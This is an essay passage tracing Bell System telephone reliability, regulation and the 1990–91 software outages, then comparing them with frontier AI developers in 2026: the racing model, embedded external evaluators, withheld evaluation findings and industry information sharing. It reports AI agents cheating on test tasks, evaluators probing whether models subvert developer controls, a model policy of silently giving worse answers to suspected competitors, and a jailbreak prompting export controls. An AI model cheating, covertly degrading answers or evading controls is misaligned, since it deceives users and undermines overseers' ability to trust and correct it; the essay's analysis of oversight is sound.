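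The FCC chose standards, adopting rules in 1975 that required a manufacturer to show that its design kept within published limits on such things as voltage and signal strength. Customers could then plug the equipment in directly. AT&T and other telephone companies fought the rules in court until 1977. Millions of people later bought telephones, answering machines and modems from other manufacturers, and the widespread damage that AT&T had warned of did not follow.

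This shows that AT&T did not need to own every telephone to protect the network, since the FCC could control the risk at the point where customers' equipment connected to the line. The products still had to meet the standards, so this does not prove that the network could have coped with any equipment.

AT&T also had a financial reason to keep the ban, because the telephones it rented to customers were part of its rate base. A million telephones with a book value of $20 each would add $20 million to the rate base and, at the rates in the earlier example, $400,000 a year to profit. Averch and Johnson found in 1962 that a regulated company may also expand into neighbouring markets, even at a loss, because the capital it invests there raises the total profit it is allowed to earn. It can then drive out companies with lower costs. The engineers who warned about foreign attachments may have been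 sincere, but their employer would have profited from the ban even if the warnings were wrong.

### Engineering culture and common ownership

Russell's history suggests that Bell's reliability owed a lot to how its engineers worked. Bancroft Gherardi, AT&T's chief engineer from 1920 to 1938, oversaw standards for almost everything the system used, including telephone poles, machine bolts and bottles of witch hazel. By the 1980s the index to Bell's standard practices ran to 969 pages.

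Much of this knowledge came from the local companies. In 1922 Gherardi asked their presidents for "frank criticism" of the standards, and replies arrived all summer. Bell's engineers had exchanged more than 400 circulars about designs and field trials between 1905 and 1914. Babcock & Wilcox, by contrast, did not warn the utilities that had bought its reactors about valves that stuck open. Bell's engineers had less reason to hide a fault, since the factory and the companies using its equipment belonged to the same group.

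Common ownership also helped in emergencies. In February 1975 a fire in a Manhattan exchange cut off about 170,000 telephones. The exchange needed a new main frame, the large rack where customers' lines meet the switching equipment, and building one normally took six months. Western Electric found one in California that was meant for another exchange and sent it on three chartered flights, according to the Association of BellTel Retirees. Workers installed it within a day. Western Electric shipped a total of 3,000 tons of equipment and material, and Bell restored service in a little over three weeks. A local company that bought from several independent suppliers would have found it hard to do the same.

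The arrangement's cost is difficult to measure. Western Electric sold mainly to its sister companies, which added what they paid to the capital on which their customers owed them a return. State regulators and the city of Chicago questioned these prices in the 1920s. Miranti notes that AT&T successfully defended the prices early in the decade.

The effects of Bell's culture and common ownership are hard to separate from those of its guaranteed return, because the company had all three for decades. All three were in place in New York in 1969 and did not prevent the breakdown there. The best comparison is with General Telephone (GTE), the largest independent company, which also had local monopolies, earned a regulated return and owned a manufacturer. In 1980 the California commission found that GTE's company in the state had failed to meet its service standards, and cut its allowed return on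 equity by half a percentage point until it met them, a reduction of $5 million a year for each $1 billion of equity.

Bell's Californian company, Pacific Telephone, seems to have done better before the state had any such standards. When the commission proposed some in 1972, the city of Los Angeles objected that they were lower than what Pacific already achieved (California Public Utilities Commission, 1972). The commission warned companies not to treat the new rules as permission to let service decline. Since regulators had not required Pacific's better service, and GTE worked under much the same financial rules, Bell's standards and management probably explain some of the difference. But one state is a small sample, and the two companies served different areas. Pacific also had failures, and in 1976 the commission ordered it to reduce a growing backlog of customers waiting for service.

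## Telephone reliability after the monopoly ended

On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local companies to settle a government antitrust suit. They became seven regional groups, while AT&T kept the long-distance network, Bell Laboratories and Western Electric. Each local company still had a monopoly in its territory and earned a regulated return on its capital. Most states kept this form of price regulation until the mid-1990s. Ownership therefore changed about ten years before the earnings rules did, which should help separate the effects of the two changes.

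The end of the monopoly is an imperfect test of how concentration affects reliability, because the equipment changed too. *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that major local companies switched calls by computer in 26% of their exchanges in 1980, a share GAO expected to reach 94% by 1994. The companies were also laying fibre-optic cable, which carries so many calls that one cut can disconnect far more people than before. Competition grew first in long-distance calls and later in local ones.

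There are also few figures from before the break-up. The FCC told its staff to start monitoring service quality only at the end of 1983, because of the break-up. FCC (1991) reported that the local Bell companies' results generally improved or held steady between 1985 and 1990. That makes a collapse in service unlikely, but the new exchanges might have improved service under any owner.

### What a price cap changes

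Price-cap regulation limits what a company may charge and lets it keep what it saves by cutting costs. The usual formula for the yearly change in its average price is

allowed change = inflation − *X* ± *Z*,

where *X* is the productivity gain the regulator expects and *Z* adjusts for events outside the company's control. Sappington (2000), in *Price Regulation and Incentives*, puts the typical American *X* at about 3%. With inflation at 4%, prices could then rise by 1%, whatever happened to the company's costs.

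A price cap removes the reward for expensive equipment that Averch and Johnson described. Spending on backup equipment or repair crews does not raise the allowed price, so a company would choose whichever was cheaper, if it paid for the extra reliability at all. Sappington points out that a capped company also keeps more of any revenue that better service brings in, so theory alone cannot predict whether quality will rise or fall.

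### Comparing states and years

Abel (2000), in *The Performance of the State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*, counted four states with price caps in 1990 and 37 in 1999. Economists could compare these states with those that kept rate-of-return regulation. But telephone companies had lobbied for the caps, and some won them by promising to meet quality standards or install modern equipment, so better service might have come from the promises rather than the caps. A company might also have provided good service for a few years to win over regulators in other states.

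The first study in Abel's review, by Tardiff and Taylor, used an index of service quality for 1990 and found that states with newer forms of regulation scored no worse than others. Few of them had price caps yet, and the study did not adjust for other differences between states. A 1998 study by Ai and Sappington, covering 1992–96, did adjust for such differences. In repair data covering only two years, households in price-cap states waited about five hours longer for a repair than those in rate-of-return states. But price-cap states had 29.9% fewer complaints to regulators per household line and 44.3% fewer per business line.

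*Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) extended the work to 1991–2002 and covered both price caps and plans under which companies shared profits with customers. Under these newer rules, companies installed lines faster, and customers reported fewer faults and were more satisfied. But the companies kept fewer of their installation promises and still took longer to make repairs.

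Their *Technical Appendix to Accompany "Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality"* has the figures closest to reliability in Bell's sense. In its simplest estimates, at the average level of local competition, price caps were associated with about one fewer unplanned failure a year for every 35 exchanges. The estimated effect on total downtime was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Repairs were quicker where local competition was stronger under rate-of-return regulation, but this link almost disappeared under price caps. These estimates do not account for how each state chose its form of price regulation, and fewer of the effects were statistically significant when the economists allowed for that.

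The results were worse for interstate access, the service through which local companies connect their customers to long-distance carriers. Overall quality fell between 1991, when the FCC introduced a price cap for this service, and 2000, according to an econometric analysis of installation times, missed appointments, faults and repair times. The analysis compared years instead of states, so other changes during the 1990s, such as the growth of internet traffic, could have contributed to the decline.

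These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different customers and different measures of quality, which can move in opposite directions. A company can save money immediately by employing fewer repair workers, which would explain the longer waits. The drop in faults may reflect newer equipment. Ai and Sappington (2002), in *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry*, found that networks were more modern under price caps than under rate-of-return regulation. This counts against the view that a guaranteed return produces the most investment, although regulators had sometimes required the new equipment in exchange for the cap.

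The evidence fairly consistently shows slower repairs under price caps, which matter more to customers whose lines have failed than to the average customer. Overall, it does not show that price caps made telephone service unreliable.

### The AT&T failure of January 1990

AT&T's worst failure came after the federal government capped its long-distance prices in 1989, but a programming error caused it. In December 1989 the company loaded new software into all 114 of its main long-distance switches to speed up their responses to one another's messages. *All Circuits are Busy Now* traces the error to a misplaced "break", a command that makes a program jump out of a block of code.

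Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained what happened next to the trade magazine *Telephony*, which Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, quotes at length:

1. On the afternoon of 15 January a piece of equipment at a New York switch developed a fault. The switch stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment, and sent a message warning the switches connected to it.
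2. The New York switch recovered and began sending calls again. The old software would have announced the recovery in a separate message. With the new software, a neighbouring switch treated the first call as the announcement and began updating its records.
3. A second call arrived before the neighbour had finished. The program then tried to carry out a meaningless instruction, and the neighbour shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem.
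4. The neighbour warned other switches that it was out of service, reset itself and began sending them calls, which set off the same error in them.

Each switch had a duplicate processor for handling these messages, but according to BTW Media, the duplicate could receive the same pattern of messages and fail in the same way. The dangerous interval was only a hundredth of a second, so the risk depended on the amount of traffic. If a recovering switch has 113 neighbours and sends each of them *r* calls a second at random, the chance that a second call follows the first within a hundredth of a second is 1 − e^(−0.01*r*). At ten calls a second this is 9.5%, so each recovery would bring down about eleven more switches. At one call every two seconds it would bring down about half a switch on average, and the chain reaction would die out. AT&T's engineers stopped the actual chain reaction by reducing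 the number of messages.

The failure of AT&T's network lasted from about 2:25 p.m. to 11:30 p.m. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reports that callers dialled 148 million calls on the network that day and 83 million got through. The network usually handled about 80 million calls on a working day, so many of the 65 million failed calls must have been repeat attempts.

AT&T still had about 70% of the long-distance market. According to *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990), its main rivals, MCI and Sprint, also used the new signalling technology but reported no trouble. AT&T's customers could reach either rival by dialling a five-digit code, though AT&T's operators at first refused to tell them so. MCI and Sprint together had less than a third of the market and could not have carried everyone's calls, but before competition customers would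 have had no other network to try.

### One wrong character in 1991

The local companies had their own software failures the next year. They were adopting Signaling System 7, a separate data network that exchanges use to set up calls. Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic had bought equipment for it from DSC Communications, a Texas manufacturer. The table uses figures from the Deseret News article *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991).

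| Date | Company | Area | Customers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Bell Atlantic | Washington, Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia | 5 million | 8 hours |
| 26 June | Pacific Bell | Los Angeles | 3 million | 3 hours |
| 1 July | Bell Atlantic | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 6 hours |
| 1 July | Pacific Bell | San Francisco | 2.4 million | 4 minutes |
| 2 July | Bell Atlantic | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 3 hours |

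A DSC programmer had typed a 6 instead of a D in a short piece of code meant to correct an earlier mistake. About 200 engineers searched for the cause at the company's headquarters and found it on 5 July.

Los Angeles had already had a similar failure on 10 June, but key operations staff at Bell Atlantic did not know about it. FCC investigators thought the companies could have avoided or limited the later outages by sharing what they knew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*. This seems to be a drawback of the break-up. Before 1984 the two companies had belonged to the same group, whose engineers circulated reports on faults and field trials. They still shared a research company, Bellcore, but that was not enough to get a warning across the country in 16 days.

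### Mandatory reporting

In September 1991 a power failure at an AT&T switching centre cut off most long-distance calls to and from New York. Air traffic control relied on the same lines, and airlines delayed or cancelled 1,174 flights. AT&T told the FCC that its staff had not followed existing procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*.

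GAO noted that the FCC had known little about how often telephone networks failed before February 1992, when it began requiring companies to report any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more. Companies had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes and send a full report within 30 days. The FCC later lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers. It also set up a council of industry leaders, including the chief executives of most big telephone companies, to recommend ways of preventing failures.

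Companies reported 54 outages between April and September 1992. GAO counted 43 outages of that size in the same months of 1991 and 24 in 1990. Reliability may have been getting worse, but GAO collected the earlier figures retrospectively by questionnaire, and companies probably keep better count when the law requires it.

### What usually stopped the telephones

Kuhn, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the FCC's reports to work out what caused 303 outages between April 1992 and March 1994 (Kuhn 1997). He measured their effect in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes.

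| Cause | Outages | Customer-minutes (millions) | Share of downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 18 | 7,527 | 44% |
| Natural events | 32 | 3,124 | 18% |
| Errors by outsiders, mostly cut cables | 73 | 2,416 | 14% |
| Errors by telephone company staff | 77 | 2,349 | 14% |
| Hardware | 56 | 1,211 | 7% |
| Software | 44 | 356 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 111 | 1% |

The share for overloads is too high because Kuhn had to count every customer of an overloaded exchange, even though calls already in progress continued. The share for software is low partly because he classed mistakes in installing software as staff errors. Even so, ordinary software faults did surprisingly little damage. About half the code in a telephone switch was for detecting and correcting errors, and the network could route calls around a failed switch.

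Kuhn put the network's availability above 99.999%, but his table suggests a lower figure for customers. The outages in it total 17.1 billion customer-minutes over two years. With roughly 150 million telephone lines in the country, that is 57 minutes per line a year, or about 99.99% availability. He may have been measuring switches instead of customers. Both figures are well above the 99.93% that Bellcore set as its objective for local networks.

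Software looks much more dangerous in GAO's figures for 1990 and 1991. It caused a fifth of the outages in that survey but accounted for 37 million of the 69.3 million customers affected, or 53%, compared with about 13% in Kuhn's data. GAO included smaller outages, but the difference is mainly due to the AT&T and DSC failures, which happened during its survey period. The five outages in the DSC table add up to about 3.5 billion customer-minutes, ten times the total for all the software failures in Kuhn's two years. Software errors were usually minor, but a few were enormous, so two quiet years are weak evidence about the risk.

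### Separate owners and shared software

The failures of 1990 and 1991 happen to cover every combination of ownership and software.

| | Same software | Different software |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner | AT&T's 114 switches failed in turn | AT&T's calls on its older signalling system still got through |
| Different owners | Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic failed on the same day | MCI and Sprint kept working when AT&T failed |

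In each of these few cases, networks clearly failed together because they ran the same program, whether or not they had the same owner. The problem continued well after the monopoly ended. In 1998, an upgrade to one Cisco switch in AT&T's data network flooded the other switches with false messages until the whole network stopped, according to IEEE's *Frame relay outage causes disruption in AT&T network*.

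Regulation had more influence on how much companies spent on reliability. A guaranteed return helped pay for Bell's duplicate processors, and state regulators later made modern equipment a condition of price caps. But a company could spend heavily on spare machines and still be vulnerable to a single mistake in the program they all ran.

Protecting a network from a flaw shared by all its switches requires some variety in their software. AT&T could have left the old program in some of its switches, much as airlines returned to older software after the A320 recall. But the new program had run for about a month before it failed, so AT&T would have had to maintain both versions for longer than that, with no sign that anything was wrong with the new one.

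## Rivalry, money and oversight among frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, are about as few as the makers of large jet engines. In December 2026 the strongest models on general sale are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. If the four had equal shares, the market's HHI would be 2,500, a level that American antitrust agencies consider highly concentrated.

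Followers trail the leaders by much less in frontier AI than in aviation. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 they have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Boeing, by comparison, took about six years to deliver its competitor to the A320neo, even though that aircraft was only a re-engined 737.

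### How many teams make a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a model to explain why more competing teams could mean more risk. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so *e* measures how much it minds losing.

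Suppose nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or the team chooses full safety if this comes to more than 1.

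If every team knows the others' skill, the result depends on Δ, the leader's lead over the runner-up. When the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own at *s* − Δ or lower. It prefers that to losing if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is at most Δ/*e*. Adding teams shrinks the average lead, which is μ/(*n* + 1).

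The table sets μ and *e* at 1, so each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The percentages illustrate the model and are not a forecast.

| Teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | Average risk if everyone does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Adding a second team increases the risk more than adding the next eight combined. This is consistent with the 737 MAX, where one rival was enough to make Boeing rush. But the result depends on *e*, which measures how much the teams mind losing. If *e* is 0.5 and no team knows its own or anyone else's skill, two teams would take full precautions, but the risk rises to 60% with five teams, so limiting the number of developers would matter a great deal.

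The teams in this model know exactly how much danger they are accepting, whereas Boeing's managers thought the MAX was safe. Under competitive pressure, they failed to check its safety more than they knowingly took risks. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, but AI developers release new systems every few months, see one another's accidents and can lose customers over them.

Rivalry between Boeing and Airbus was intense partly because each order strengthened the winner for years. Among AI developers, this kind of advantage may build faster if their models speed up their research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI, with substantial uncertainty.

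### Safety choices that cost something

Developers sometimes give up capability for safety. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot also can't stop people who download the model from training it further.

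Anthropic seems to have made a more expensive choice. In *USA* (2026), a written question and answer from the UK Parliament, the MP David Reed asks about the company's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The cost depends on how long the pause lasts and what rivals release in the meantime. If open-weight models stay four to ten months behind the frontier, a longer pause would let them match the models Anthropic already sells.

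A company that slows down alone bears the whole competitive disadvantage, which is one reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for developers to "pace the frontier" and has since proposed a legal limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Anthropic's own acceleration does not prove him insincere. A team in the racing model can also prefer a slower race while running fast in the current one.

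Rivalry alone does not determine safety, since companies facing the same rivals have different results. Gray Swan, a security company, used 25 scenarios to test how often AI agents cheat on tasks and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
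| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's two models differ almost eightfold in how often they cheated on the test task, although they are sold in the same market. Boeing's two versions of MCAS, on the MAX and on the military tanker, showed a similar contrast. The Google models come from different generations, so the gap may partly reflect recent progress in training. Cheating on a test task is also very different from causing a catastrophe. Still, the gap is large enough that a developer's own choices could matter a good deal.

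### Revenue without a guarantee

Frontier developers have neither the Bell System's assured return on capital nor its protection from competitors.

| | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over a year | About twelvefold | Almost threefold |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion, adjusted |

Anthropic's figures come from a securities filing reported by Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, so the difference in revenue is smaller than it looks. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

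Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, mainly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. A telephone company with commitments like these would have asked its regulator for higher prices, but Anthropic has to find more customers.

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) dates the company's prospectus to 26 October. Madsen's study of airlines suggests one danger is that managers may trim safety spending to hit a profit target. Nobody has tested whether this happens at AI companies.

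Some of the money goes to outside checks. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, on top of whatever it spends on its own safety staff.

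The developers' finances show no simple relationship to their results on the cheating tests. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue and had the lowest cheating rate, while Google, whose parent company is very profitable, had both the highest rate and a middling one. Five models are far too few to show that money makes no difference, but Boeing's record also gives reason to doubt that wealth makes a supplier careful.

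### Evaluators inside the companies

The Boeing employees who certified the company's aircraft acted for a regulator that could revoke their authority. Most AI evaluation is not overseen by such a regulator. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, whose testing is voluntary. In December a British minister said that the institute continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment and had a strong relationship with Anthropic.

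Outside evaluators used to see models mainly shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company during development, and because many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Similarly, the FAA's final inspection came too late to catch Boeing's door-plug mistake.

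Both leading developers have now given independent evaluators internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR access like an employee's. According to Syzov's *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (2026, in Ukrainian), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and the company encourages staff to talk to them. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in big banks.

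OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing assessments by four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

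| | Boeing's representatives | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | METR | Transluce |
| Who grants the authority or access | The FAA, under federal law | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the company may keep out of a public report | No public report | Material in narrow, preset categories | Non-public information, and any result on internal-only models |
| Who can stop the product | The FAA | Anthropic | OpenAI |

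The evaluators are more independent of the developer than Boeing's representatives were of Boeing, but they have much less authority. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce takes no payment and can report what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

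Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the programme breaks Altman's pledge but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

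Anthropic's arrangement also has critics. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is small, has authority only as long as Anthropic allows it, and has some staff with close social ties to AI companies. METR disclosed those ties itself. An auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw. The FAA office that supervised Boeing was also understaffed, but it had legal authority.

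Money could compromise evaluators as well. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it and acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. American utilities had a neater solution in INPO, which belonged to the whole industry and issued ratings that affected every member's insurance.

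### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

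METR's staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

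METR's verdict was harsher than those most regulators reached about Boeing before the crashes. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but let METR publish it in full. However, METR had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's staff got their laptops.

In November METR published what it had learned from much deeper access. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Evaluators with deeper access will usually have to leave more out of what they publish.

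The deeper access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public report, Anthropic put the speed-up in its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said it had plausibly passed that factor, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The two versions don't flatly contradict each other, but the public one would have left readers surer than Anthropic was. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

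A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full text. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and writing that the refusal strengthened concerns about companies putting competition before public safety.

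The racing model gives some support to Anthropic's secrecy, because teams in the model take bigger risks when they know more about one another's skill. It does not explain why a parliamentary committee could not read the report in confidence. American nuclear operators also kept INPO's reports from the public, but their regulator had copies.

### Too important to stop?

Regulators struggled to punish Boeing because airlines could not switch to another supplier. The US government has been less hesitant with AI companies. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their release, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Techdirt reports that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government.

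So no developer was too important to interrupt in mid-2026, at least when its newest models had been on sale for only about a week. Withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and armed forces had relied on for two years would be harder. France's nuclear regulator faced a similar problem, since it could delay some inspections but had no way to add spare generating capacity.

A government that can easily change suppliers can punish a developer for being careful as well as for being careless, so its willingness to act against a developer does not by itself show concern for safety. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had tried to punish Anthropic for seeking limits on military use, including on autonomous decisions to kill, according to Techdirt, whose commentary strongly favors the company. The dispute went to federal court (Techdirt's *Hegseth's War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment*,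 2026). Days after the department's move, Altman told OpenAI's staff that they did not get to weigh in on military operations.

Changing suppliers is much easier in frontier AI than in aviation. A business can send the same request to another company's model the same day, though it will have to retest whatever it built around the first one. An airline leaving Boeing may wait a decade for Airbus planes. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work, which would give customers for that work another option.

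However, the rivals might not have the capacity to serve everyone. If all Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI at third-quarter prices, OpenAI would have to sell 2.7 times as much, or somewhat less after adjusting for the difference in accounting. Computing power is already scarce. MCI and Sprint likewise could not have carried all of AT&T's calls in 1990.

### Few builders or many

People who favour a small number of closely watched developers can cite the racing model and the limited number of evaluators. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could not put six people in each of fifty companies. A closed developer can also withdraw a dangerous model, as Anthropic did in June, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to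 build working attacks before users had received the fixes.

The opposing view is that a few companies will miss errors that a wider community would find. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay on the computer scientist Andy Konwinski's website, argues that "safety is error correction" and that aviation and medicine improved because people could openly challenge assumptions. It also objects to private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. Anthropic had adopted a policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training a competitor, but dropped it after researchers complained. AT&T likewise decided what counted as a threat to its network when it banned other companies' telephones.

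Aviation supports only part of this argument, because it has many people looking for faults but only two main makers of large airliners. The essay's proposal is closer to aviation's arrangement than its title suggests. It calls for a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, to give outside scientists state-of-the-art models and enough computing power to study them, but concedes that the commons could not match the largest developers' budgets.

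Such a commons would need its own near-frontier models or access to closed ones. Building its own would add another competitor, though perhaps one with less reason to hurry. Access to closed models would depend on the same companies that now decide what METR may publish.

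## Shared lessons and shared defects among frontier AI developers

The companies that decide what METR may publish also control what safety information they share with one another. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. The forum is AI's closest equivalent to aviation's CAST or the nuclear industry's INPO.

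*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines what industry consortia could do for AI, drawing four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power. It describes consortia as "key to improving safety outcomes" in both industries and concludes that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI because they draw on the companies' own expertise and resources.

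"Key" is a strong word given the evidence, since nobody has cleanly separated the effects of CAST or INPO from those of other changes. Both groups also had regulators behind them. The FAA made CAST's terrain warnings compulsory, and INPO had little effect on the Peach Bottom plant until the NRC shut the plant down. Simpson and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they don't expect the companies to do everything themselves.

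### What the Forum's members share

The six companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent a year working out its scope, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security.

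Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits this sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvements are.

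The Forum's examples of weaknesses are all attacks, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The fault that brought down two 737 MAXs came from the manufacturer's own design. The agreement mentions flaws in a model's "intended functionality", so it might cover a comparable mistake in training an AI model. But companies have more reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes than about somebody else's attack.

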